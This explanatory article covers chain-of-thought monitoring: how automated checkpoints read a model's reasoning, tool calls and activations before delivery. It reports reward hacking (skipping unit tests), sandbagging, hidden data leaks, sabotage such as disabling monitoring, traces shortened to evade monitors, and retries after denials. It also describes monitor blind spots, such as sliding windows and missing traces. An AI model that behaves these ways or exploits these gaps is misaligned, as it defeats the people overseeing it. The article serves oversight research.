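# Checking a language model's reasoning before its answer is delivered: what integrity checkpoints detect and miss

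## What is an integrity checkpoint, and what does it read?

An integrity checkpoint is an automated check on what a language model has written that runs before anyone receives the result. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. The checkpoint reads this trace, usually along with the answer and any action the model is about to take. The outcome of the check determines whether the response is delivered, held for review or blocked. Researchers mostly call this practice chain-of-thought monitoring.

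Suppose a shop uses such a model as its support assistant. The assistant can look up orders and call the shop's payments system, but its instructions forbid it to refund more than $50 without staff approval. A customer wants $180 back for a pair of headphones. The trace covers the order history, the $50 limit, and then a "goodwill" code that lets the payments system pay out without approval. It ends with a plan to get the customer to confirm the card and then issue the refund under that code. The answer that follows is an apology and a request for the last four digits of the card. Nothing in it is rude, false or dangerous, and a person who saw only the answer would let it through.

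### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in everything written so far, computes, and adds one more token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a loop, with $S_0$ for the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ for the model's computation and $\oplus$ for "append":

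$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Only the text carries information from one step to the next. (Models do store some intermediate results for speed, but they could recompute these from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. That person can still solve a long problem by writing partial results on the board.

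Using the trace as a whiteboard also improves performance, because one pass through the model performs a limited amount of computation and some problems need more. For example, when the task is to repeatedly square a number and take the remainder, each round needs the result of the one before. Earlier theoretical work had shown that without a trace, a transformer (the network design behind nearly all leading language models) of fixed depth and finite precision can solve only problems in a class called $TC^0$. Roughly, these are problems that many simple processors could solve in parallel in a fixed number of rounds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that written intermediate steps dramatically raised accuracy on repeated squaring and other serial tasks, especially in shallow models.

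Gains on ordinary exam problems were large too. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, while o1, the company's first reasoning model, solved 74%. The two models differed in training as well as in their use of a trace, so the trace cannot explain the whole gap.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training. An experimental model, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error from two equally weighted rewards. One was for correct final answers, which a program could check. The other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew steadily longer. Some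 of its traces also became hard to read, mixing English and Chinese in the same passage. When training R1, the model it later released, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

So the trace is a by-product of training for right answers, and it is readable partly because the developer accepts a trade-off to make it so. It therefore differs from a log, which records what a program did. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this sort of training makes correct answers more likely "with no guarantees of trace correctness". Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that builds each number from the earlier ones needs the first five to reach 42, but someone who reads those five learns nothing about the formula. The program could even add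 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would still reach 42, but the list would mislead anyone else who read it.

Actual transformers can do something similar. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that, with suitable training data, models could do better on certain problems by producing rows of meaningless dots in place of reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning traces are worth monitoring even though they are incomplete. Sufficiently hard tasks force a transformer to write out some of its working, and models tend to use words roughly as people do because they first learn from human writing. The paper also notes that training rewards an answer for looking helpful and harmless but typically puts no such direct pressure on the trace, which may therefore contain things that the model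 has learned to leave out of its answer. The goodwill code in the refund case is an example.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Levy and colleagues deny that the trace, read as English, explains the computation. A checkpoint can work without such an explanation, provided that traces tend to look different when something is wrong. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from the material it is given. How often traces omit what mattered has to be measured by experiment, and it varies a good deal with the model and the task.

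### What the monitor has in front of it

The raw trace is the reasoning text exactly as the model wrote it. A reasoning summary is a shortened or reworded version, which a provider may show in place of the raw trace. A hidden trace is a raw trace that the provider keeps from its users, although the provider's own checks may still read it. OpenAI hid the raw traces of o1 and showed a summary written by a model, while DeepSeek let users of R1 see the raw trace. If the shop rents its assistant from a provider that hides traces, the shop's own checkpoint may have only a summary to read, and a summary can easily omit the one sentence about the goodwill code.

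The monitor is the part of the checkpoint that does the reading. It may be a fixed rule, such as a search for the name of the refund function; a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories; or a full language model with written instructions about what to look for. Language-model monitors are now common for agents, which are models that act through software tools, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Such a monitor reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its trace, or both.

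Tool calls are a different kind of evidence from the trace because, as Kambhampati and colleagues note, they must have a meaning outside the model. A call to the payments system moves $180 whether or not the surrounding text means anything. Some developers also monitor activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. The internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation and finally human responders.

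A monitor raises a flag when it reports that something may be wrong. Flagging the goodwill plan would be a correct detection, and passing it would be a miss. Suppose instead that the model considers the goodwill code in its trace, rejects it because the sum is over the limit, and asks for the card digits only so that a staff member can handle the refund. A monitor that flags every mention of the code would also flag this response, which would be a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound responses that it flags.

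Builders of monitors usually have to trade false alarms against missed cases. When AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests, staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treated the monitor's counts as a lower bound on the cheating because it was bound to miss some cases.

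### Between generation and delivery

The checkpoint runs after the model has generated a response and before the response has any effect. According to Korbak and colleagues, the system can block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. In the shop, the request for the card digits would never reach the customer, and the $180 would still be in the shop's account. A colleague might take over the conversation, or read the draft alongside its trace and decide what to do.

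Training a model to behave well happens earlier and changes the model itself. If it succeeds, plans like the goodwill refund become rarer in every conversation. A checkpoint judges a single response without changing the model. In 2024, OpenAI gave a reason for keeping the two separate: developers cannot learn anything from a trace if they also train it to comply with policy.

An output filter runs at the same point as the checkpoint but reads only the answer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built at OpenAI to detect sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. A filter of this kind would correctly find none of these in the assistant's apology and its question about the card.

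An output-only monitor that reads tool calls as well as answers could catch the refund a turn later, when the assistant tried to issue it. That may be soon enough if the monitor can hold the call before the payments system acts on it. The trace reader gets the plan earlier, along with its purpose. The call alone may not show whether the code was there to get round the limit, because a $180 goodwill refund might be proper if a manager had approved it.

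Reviewing logs afterwards can use all the same evidence, including the reasoning trace, but it happens too late to stop a payment, for example. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents. A checkpoint is a form of monitoring during use that can also stop an answer or action.

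The idea of reading traces for safety is nearly as old as the modern output filter. In August 2022, the same month that OpenAI's researchers published their content classifier, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which people or other models would supervise a model by reading its written reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it gave monitoring as one of its reasons for hiding the raw trace, and suggested that it might one day check traces for signs that the model was manipulating its user. In March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, by a team at OpenAI, presented reasoning models as a promising new opportunity for oversight. In July 2025, a joint paper by Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and several universities and smaller organisations recommended investing in trace monitoring alongside other safety methods, and warned that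 the opportunity to monitor traces might not last.

### Three meanings of "integrity"

People who build and study these checks use "integrity" for several largely unrelated properties. Often they mean that the model followed its instructions. For instance, the company Mnemom offers an Agent Integrity Protocol that analyses an agent's reasoning before the agent acts and issues a verdict between turns. To judge whether a model followed its instructions, a monitor needs the instructions, as well as the model's trace and actions to compare with them. The goodwill plan fails by this standard, though it might do well by others. Its reasoning is sound, because the code does skip the approval step, and the trace is quite open about what the assistant is going to do.

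Integrity can also mean that the reasoning is sound. Suppose the shop allows the assistant to refund any item within 30 days of purchase. The customer bought the headphones 34 days ago, but the assistant miscounts in its trace, gets 29, and approves the refund. The trace is consistent with the policy, so the monitor can't catch the error from the policy alone. It needs the order date and has to redo the subtraction. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) measures soundness with a "Reasoning Integrity Score", for which a second language model judges whether each step is valid in its context. Checking only the final answer isn't enough, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

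*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also has a "Reasoning Integrity Score", but this one concerns whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. For part of the score, the experimenters had a model write a trace, handed the trace back with a wrong final answer attached, and asked whether the model agreed. The more often it agreed, the lower the score. If a model endorses an answer that its own reasoning contradicts, there are grounds for suspecting that the reasoning didn't determine its original answer. The test is indirect, though, because a model could follow its trace closely when working alone and still agree when someone suggests a different answer.

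In the shop, an unfaithful trace might give the broken headphones as the reason for the refund, when the deciding factor was the customer's threat to post a bad review, which the trace never mentions. The headphones may well have arrived broken, and every step in the trace may be valid. To find the real cause, a tester would have to delete the threat, run the model again and see whether the decision changed. Korbak and colleagues describe a related test, in which the researcher alters the trace and checks whether the answer changes too. A checkpoint that reads a single response once can't make these comparisons because it has no second run.

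## How does a checkpoint reach a verdict, and can it do so before delivery?

When a checkpoint reads a single response once, its software extracts the reasoning trace from the model's output and sends it to the monitor with the applicable rules and some record of the conversation so far. The monitor returns a verdict in a fixed format. Depending on the verdict, other code delivers the response, attaches a warning, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. Much of this is ordinary software. The harder decisions are what sort of monitor to use and whether to delay delivery until it has finished reading.

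### The procedure in one design

Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol (AIP)* (2026) covers all of these steps. It uses the term "integrity checkpoint" for the record that a check leaves behind, not for the check itself. The project is small. Mnemom created the code repository on 10 February 2026, and seventeen days after its first release the JavaScript package had six stars on GitHub and about 2,000 downloads. The protocol's documents describe how it is designed to work, but they are not evidence that it catches misbehaving agents.

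Each provider packages reasoning traces differently, so AIP extracts them with separate adapters for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus a fallback that searches the raw text for anything that looks like reasoning. Mnemom assigns a confidence value of 1.0 to Anthropic's format, 0.9 to the other two and 0.3 to the fallback. The values cover only whether the software has found the right text, so a trace with a value of 1.0 may still be unfaithful.

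Some models expose little or no reasoning for the software to extract. Mnemom runs a gateway, which relays traffic between the customer's application and the model provider and applies the protocol to it. The gateway gets only reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, and Mnemom lists its support for them as partial. For a model that shows no reasoning, the gateway enters a "synthetic" clear verdict. NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content*, a guide to its NeMo Guardrails software, includes a sample check that also approves a response if it finds no reasoning trace. These defaults stop the software from failing when a customer switches models, but they also mean that a long run of clear verdicts may include responses whose reasoning no monitor read.

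Reasoning traces are sometimes missing. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on long simulated hacking tasks. Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the interface that customers use, according to a passage from OpenAI's safety report quoted by the technology news site The Stack. A third-party checkpoint that relied on those summaries and approved every step without one would, at worst, have approved four out of five steps unchecked. A more cautious designer could send every response without a trace for review, but would then have to review every response from models that never show one.

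The rules come from an alignment card, a file that lists the values an agent should serve, the actions it may take on its own, the actions it must never take, and the conditions under which it must ask someone. Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, a companion project that defines the card, gives the example of a shopping agent that may search, compare and recommend. The agent must refer any purchase above $100 to a person, and it must never share credentials or take out a subscription.

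A card for the refund assistant would list order look-ups as allowed and set a trigger for refunds above $50. A monitor given this card has a good chance of recognising the goodwill code as a way round the trigger. If the person who wrote the card forgot to include the trigger, the same monitor could reasonably pass the plan. Mnemom similarly says that passing its own verification means the agent's behaviour matches the card, which may itself be a bad one.

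The monitor's prompt also contains what Mnemom calls conscience values, which are either hard limits or softer concerns, and a session window of recent checkpoint records. The window is meant to reveal drift, in which each step looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole is moving toward something unacceptable. Mnemom's sample record has a window of ten. If the window slides forward, anything the monitor noted at the first turn is gone by the twelfth, so the monitor can miss drift that is slow enough.

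A language model then reads all this. Mnemom's example is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap Anthropic model. The sample code in *agent-integrity-proto*, Mnemom's Python version of the protocol, limits the model's reply to 1,024 tokens. The result is a structured record containing the verdict, a confidence score, a list of concerns, the time the analysis took, and a hash of the trace, a short fingerprint that can later be used to check which text the monitor read.

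A verdict of *clear* lets the agent continue, *review_needed* calls for a warning or a pause, and *boundary_violation* calls for a block. The monitor does not enforce these verdicts. In Mnemom's sample code, the customer's application requests a verdict and then either runs the action or passes the concerns to someone else, so a flagged action could still run if the developer ignored the verdict.

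The gateway can act without the developer's help, but its default mode, *observe*, only records violations. In *nudge* mode, the gateway adds feedback to the agent's next request to encourage the agent to correct itself. Only *enforce* mode blocks responses, and only when the application waits for complete responses. If the application streams the response, showing it piece by piece as the model writes, *enforce* works like *nudge* mode instead.

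For the refund assistant, a nudge would come after the request for the card digits but before the payment, which might be good enough. The assistant would also learn from it that something reads its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, describes one test in which telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace could make it shorten the trace disproportionately. The shortened traces occasionally got past monitors that read only the trace.

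Mnemom acknowledges several limits. The protocol may detect injected instructions, which attackers plant in text that the agent reads, but it doesn't keep them from reaching the model. It can't cancel a response mid-stream. Sufficiently well-crafted text can fool the monitor, because the monitor is also a language model.

Published figures for the delay differ. Mnemom's overview gives about two seconds per check, and its sample record lists 1.847 seconds. *Building a Live Adversarial Arena for AI Safety Testing* (Garden, 2026), a post from inside the company, reports an average of 13.8 seconds, nearly seven times as long, without explaining the difference. That average comes from an in-house test in which fifteen attacking agents had made more than 3,200 attempts to get past the system. The system flagged 91.8% of the attempts, up from roughly 40% when the test began. The post gives no false-alarm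 rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged every response would have scored 100%. The detection rate also rose while the defenders were adapting to these particular attackers, so the rise is a poor guide to how the system would perform against new ones.

### Rules, classifiers and prompted models

NeMo Guardrails is a more modest tool that runs within the customer's own application. It stores the trace as `bot_thinking` and lets the developer write checks that run before the message is sent. If a check fails, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer. NVIDIA's examples have no alignment card, session window or middle verdict, but they include two very different kinds of monitor.

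One of NVIDIA's sample checkpoints is a fixed rule that blocks the answer if the trace contains "confidential" or "internal only". Such a rule takes almost no time or computing, and anyone can see why it fired. But it easily makes mistakes, such as blocking an answer because the trace includes a reminder not to reveal confidential figures, or missing a plan to reveal the unpublished price list. Another NVIDIA sample ignores capitalization and searches for "trade secret" and similar phrases, but it can still make both kinds of mistake. NVIDIA says the samples are for teaching and tells developers not to paste them into working products.

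Rules work much better on tool calls than on prose. A call to the refund function has a name and an amount, so a rule can hold every call above $50. But when the assistant mentions the goodwill code in prose, no such rule can determine whether it means to use the code or reject it.

NVIDIA's other kind of monitor is a prompted language model, which can make that distinction. The developer writes the policy in ordinary words, adds the message and the trace, and asks the model whether the application should block the message. To change the policy, the developer only has to edit the text. However, this monitor requires a second model call for every response, and it may give different verdicts on similar cases or reach the wrong verdict when a trace is persuasive.

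The five-line policy in NVIDIA's sample prompt covers only the message, which should contain nothing explicit, abusive, harmful or racially insensitive, and should be polite if it is a refusal. If the refund assistant's response went through this check, the monitor could read the whole goodwill plan in the prompt and still reasonably answer "No, don't block it." Giving a monitor the trace achieves little unless the policy specifies what to look for there.

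A trained classifier falls between the two in speed and flexibility. Developers train it on examples of text labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It can detect a problem even when the wording matches no rule, and it is usually much smaller than a general language model. But it normally returns a score without a reason, and it covers only the categories in its training data, so a classifier for dangerous biology could not assess a goodwill refund.

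OpenAI's system for catching customers who misuse Astra first uses fast classifiers to decide which conversations need further review. These check only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them use the model's activations, and OpenAI has to train and tune those separately for each model. If any classifier fires, the conversation goes to a specially trained second model, a "safety reasoner", which assigns the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This system targets harmful content. OpenAI uses a separate monitor to check the trace for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions.

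The saving from two tiers is simple to work out. If the first tier costs $c_1$ per response, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of all responses, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Suppose the first tier uses 1% as much compute as generating the response, the second uses 50%, and 4% of responses go on to the second. Checking then uses an average of 1% + 0.04 × 50%, or 3%. Running the second tier alone on every response would use 50%.

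Using two tiers lowers detection somewhat, because the second tier checks only what the first tier flags. If the first tier flags a share $d_1$ of the real problems and the second recognises a share $d_2$ of those, the pair detects a share $d_1 d_2$. With shares of 95% and 90%, that is 85.5%. OpenAI's rule that any one classifier can trigger the second tier raises $d_1$, but it also raises $p$.

### What to do with a flag

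A yes-or-no verdict allows only one reaction to every flag, though flags vary widely in seriousness. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and had a monitor grade the results from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 of them (0.06%) a grade of 3 or more, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Another 13.62% got a 1 or a 2.

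Staff would read about one task in seven if they reviewed every grade above zero, but only about one in 1,600 if they reviewed just grades 3 and 4. Very few companies would accept the larger workload and almost any could manage the smaller one, so a workable checkpoint needs grades, or at least a middle verdict like Mnemom's. The right cutoffs depend on how often the monitor is wrong at each grade.

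A block may not stop an agent either, because the agent can try again. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can deny a command before it runs. OpenAI tested what its models did immediately after a denial. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around the denial in 7.3% of runs, nearly always by resubmitting much the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review. Astra made no such attempts.

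These attempts are a practical reason to keep a record of a checkpoint's verdicts. If each check starts afresh, an agent needs only a few tries to get past a monitor that misses one attempt in ten. With a record of the first block, the next check could be stricter with a near-identical request.

### When the check runs

The same monitor can do its reading at several points, and the choice determines what is already beyond recall when the verdict arrives.

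| When the check runs | What can get out before the verdict | Who waits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the complete response, before release | Nothing from that response | Every user, for the whole response and then the check | NeMo Guardrails; Mnemom's *enforce* mode without streaming |
| On the stream, while the model writes | Text that the user has already seen | Users whose response triggers a closer check | OpenAI's activation classifiers |
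| Between an agent's turns | The text of the last turn, and any action the application ran without waiting | The agent, once per turn | AIP |
| Alongside the agent's work | Any number of finished messages and actions | Nobody, unless the monitor stops the work | OpenAI's misalignment monitoring |

Holding the complete response is the safest of these options and the most annoying, because people used to watching an answer appear see nothing until the model has finished and the monitor has read everything. It helps a little that models write the trace before the answer. The monitor can start reading the trace while the model is still writing, and a bad plan can trigger a block before the answer begins. A verdict at that point covers only the plan, since there is no answer yet to compare with the trace.

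Checking the answer as it streams avoids most of the wait. OpenAI's classifiers monitor the model's activations during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks the rest or resumes. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases. Most users never notice the check, and an innocent user who triggers it sees a short pause. But the system can't retract text the user has already seen, so if the classifier reacts halfway through a dangerous procedure, the user still has the first half.

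Stream checks favour cheap monitors for a reason of arithmetic. Suppose a prompted model rereads the whole response each time another piece arrives. For a response in $n$ pieces, it reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

pieces in total. With ten pieces that is 55, against ten for a single reading at the end. Storing the results of earlier readings can bring the cost down, and reading each piece by itself avoids the problem completely, but a plan that stretches over two pieces may then look harmless in both. A classifier that works on activations as the model produces each token has much less rereading to do.

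AIP runs its check in the gaps between an agent's turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, the application runs the call, and the result goes back to the model for the next turn. Over thirty turns, a two-second check adds one minute, while a check at Garden's average of 13.8 seconds adds almost seven. In a conversation with a person, much of this delay may go unnoticed, because even the slower check has time to finish while the refund customer looks for the card and types four digits.

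The protection a check between turns provides depends on when the application runs the tool call. Mnemom's sample code gets the verdict before running the call. If a developer reversed those two steps to save time, the check would still happen between turns, but a refund, for example, would already have gone through.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent usually causes no delay, but it still has to read everything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the internal system, which checks the company's own training runs and tests, uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies a good deal. This system also works in tiers, and the 20% already reflects the computing they save. The same monitor would need about as much computing if it held every response until it had finished checking, so running it alongside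 the agent mainly saves waiting time.

OpenAI aims to issue an internal alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. Staff should then pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour is quick for a human investigation, but an agent can run many commands in that time. For customers, OpenAI relies on automatic stops.

### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

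Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it would put a trace-reading monitor on the public version of the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the monitor as a set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. It covers all use of Astra with tools in ChatGPT, in Codex and through the Responses API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. The monitor also reads all of the conversation's inputs and outputs.

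OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so its role is closer to stopping the agent quickly than to approving each action in advance.

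What the monitor can stop depends on how the customer's software keeps track of a conversation. If a Responses request has OpenAI preserve the model's reasoning between calls, uses a WebSocket (a connection that stays open), or uses OpenAI's compaction (which condenses a long conversation), the monitor can recognise that the request continues an earlier conversation and can block it. If a request uses none of these, the monitor still reads it and can alert the customer, but it can't connect the request to earlier ones or stop the conversation automatically.

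OpenAI excludes requests made through Chat Completions, its other interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Other safety checks still apply to those requests. For a company like the shop, a seemingly routine engineering decision about storing conversations therefore becomes a decision about safety. One option lets OpenAI stop the assistant, while another sends the shop an alert, provided someone has set up a system to receive it.

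When the monitor stops a conversation before a response has begun, the customer's software gets a `misalignment_policy_violation` error instead. The error can also arrive partway through a stream, after the software has received some of the output and perhaps displayed it. In both cases the conversation is over, because the API has no general way to resume it. OpenAI tells developers not to send further actions from that conversation or retry automatically, and to keep the relevant records and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

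People who use Astra in ChatGPT or Codex often have more choice. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* distinguishes paused chats from ended ones. After a pause, the user can read the findings, review the agent's recent actions and, where the option is available, let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and may pause the same conversation again. In some settings, such as on mobile or under an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data, the chat ends and the user gets no detailed explanation.

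This is the "hold for a person" verdict, with the user as the person. That makes sense when the question is what the user meant, since nobody else knows better. It works less well when the user stands to benefit. A customer whose $180 refund is on hold is a poor choice to check it against the shop's refund limit, so a company that builds on the API would need to send such cases to its own staff.

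The alerts give a customer little information. The first message contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to fetch a category of concern and some other details. The field for the reason may be empty, and if it isn't, it describes the category rather than what happened. If the `request_paused` field is "true", OpenAI has registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. The customer has to check its own records to find that out.

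Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The monitor may reach its verdict after the agent has deleted a file or sent data to another company, and blocking the next request won't restore the file or bring the data back. OpenAI has set the external system's thresholds conservatively, but it acknowledges that the monitor can miss misaligned behaviour and that harm can occur before it steps in. It also expects that the system may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running agent tasks.

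Suppose the refund assistant runs on Astra, in a conversation that the system can stop. The goodwill plan is in the trace of the first turn, and the assistant issues the payment only after the customer replies, which may leave the monitor enough time. If the card details were already on file, the assistant could plan and issue the refund within a few seconds, and the $180 might be gone before the verdict. The monitor might not object at all, because OpenAI's examples concern data and destructive changes, and the refund would break the shop's instruction but is what the customer asked for.

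For consequential actions, OpenAI advises developers to keep asking for human approval whether or not the monitor is running. The shop could have its payments system hold every refund above $50 until a staff member approves it, with no exception for goodwill codes. This check uses only the amount and happens before the money moves.

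## What misconduct do checkpoints catch, and does reading the reasoning help?

A checkpoint can enforce a rule about refund amounts without reading the trace, but other misconduct is harder to detect without it. Code that passes its tests may solve the problem or may only be written to pass them, and a wrong answer may be a mistake or a lie. To find out whether the trace helps in such cases, researchers give two monitors the same episodes, show the trace to only one of them, and compare what they catch.

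### Cheating on coding tasks

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes an early comparison of this kind, which OpenAI ran while training a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model received a partly written code repository and had to make it pass all its unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of the code. It could do so by finishing the code or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking because the model earns the reward without doing the work.

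The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with a prompt telling it what to look for. One version saw only the agent's actions (its code patches and commands). A second version also saw the trace and was far more effective. In OpenAI's chart of the hacks each version caught over the course of training, the band for hacks that only the first version caught is barely visible.

The model often wrote bluntly in its traces, and "Let's hack" was a common phrase. In one example, it reasoned that it could add a function that makes the testing software skip every test, and then added it. A competent reviewer could have spotted this from the patch, which contains the words "Skipping all tests". OpenAI's case for reading the trace depends more on large changes, where a planted bug could be anywhere in 10,000 lines of new code.

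The chart compares the monitors with each other and would omit any hack that both missed, so it can't show what share of all cheating either one caught. The traces also came from a model that OpenAI had not penalised for incriminating thoughts. When OpenAI did penalise them, the model still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it.

### Tests with known answers

To count misses, a researcher needs some independent way of knowing what the agent did. A team at OpenAI built a suite of tests for this in 2025 and later released most of it, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe. In each test an agent does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and a grader supplies the true answer. The suite has three types of test:

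- Intervention tests change the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor has to say whether the change affected the result.
- Process tests use problems with very few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- Outcome-property tests measure something about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict the measurement.

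The suite's score, called g-mean², combines the detection rate (TPR, for true positive rate) with the share of sound cases that the monitor passes (TNR, for true negative rate):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 80% of the real problems and 10% of the sound cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

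In intervention tests, an agent given a hint pointing to answer B might have picked B anyway. The tests therefore run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose the agent picks B in 21 of the runs with the hint and 6 of the runs without it. The shares are 0.7 and 0.2, so the hint accounts for (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 71%, of the B answers in the hinted runs. A monitor's score shouldn't drop because it doesn't attribute the remaining 29% to the hint.

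With so few runs, a useless hint will often seem to work. The original version of the suite kept every problem with a positive estimated effect, including many where the effect was only noise. The revised version uses 18 runs from each group to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to score the monitor.

This correction removed one of the team's findings. Late in one model's training, monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). After the correction, too few problems from that period showed a real effect to support any score. The model had given wrong answers, but often not the ones the hint suggested, so the monitors had been losing points for missing sandbagging that probably wasn't there.

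OpenAI used the suite on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. As in the 2025 work, monitors that read the trace, alone or with the actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and scores generally rose with the length of the trace.

A short trace may leave out the evidence. Most of the gap between Astra and Sol came from Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. On one set of health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that appeared unrelated to that opinion.

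Astra's actions and final answers were easier to judge than Sol's, in two of the tests because Astra more often mentioned in its answer the hint it had used. Reading the trace still helped with Astra, but its advantage over reading the output was smaller than with Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

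A model's wording also affects how easily a monitor can judge its behavior. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. Astra's descriptions were harder for the monitor to judge, though OpenAI doesn't treat them as proof of deliberate concealment.

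A better monitor can make up for some of this. Guan and colleagues point out that a trace can skip any step the monitor can fill in. A model that can recall 2 × 2 = 4 won't write it down during a long multiplication, and a monitor that can recall it too can still follow the working. In principle, a more knowledgeable monitor can fill in more steps.

A stronger monitor helps little when the evidence is missing from the reasoning trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with rewards that favoured behaviour their designers didn't want. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised g-mean² by an average of only 0.09 on the intervention measure and 0.12 on a measure of whether the monitor recognised the intent to earn the reward. Most failures were misses. In some training runs, the trace had shrunk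 to phrases such as "Output code". When the traces stayed long and included a draft of the solution, the monitor flagged the hacking correctly.

### Where the actions give more away

According to OpenAI's tests of Astra, a monitor that sees only actions can usually catch highly destructive ones. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is much harder to detect from actions alone because a poor result on a safety test looks much the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to. The reasoning trace may be the only way to tell the two apart, so sandbagging is hard to catch when the trace is unhelpful. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

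Deliberate concealment complicates the comparison. In one OpenAI test, the agent had to write a conference recap and smuggle confidential quarterly figures into it. Both models tested, Sol and Astra, leaked the figures. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image data, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments in the web page, where they stood out. Action-only monitors caught Astra more often because it was worse at hiding the figures.

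In OpenAI's hardest sabotage test, agents worked in a copy of the company's own systems. OpenAI gave them a real coding task and a second, secret task, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights, and told them to hide the second task from the monitors. The reasoning trace alone was poor evidence of sabotage. Monitors that saw the agents' actions detected significantly more sabotage than those that saw only the trace, and monitors that saw both caught almost all of it.

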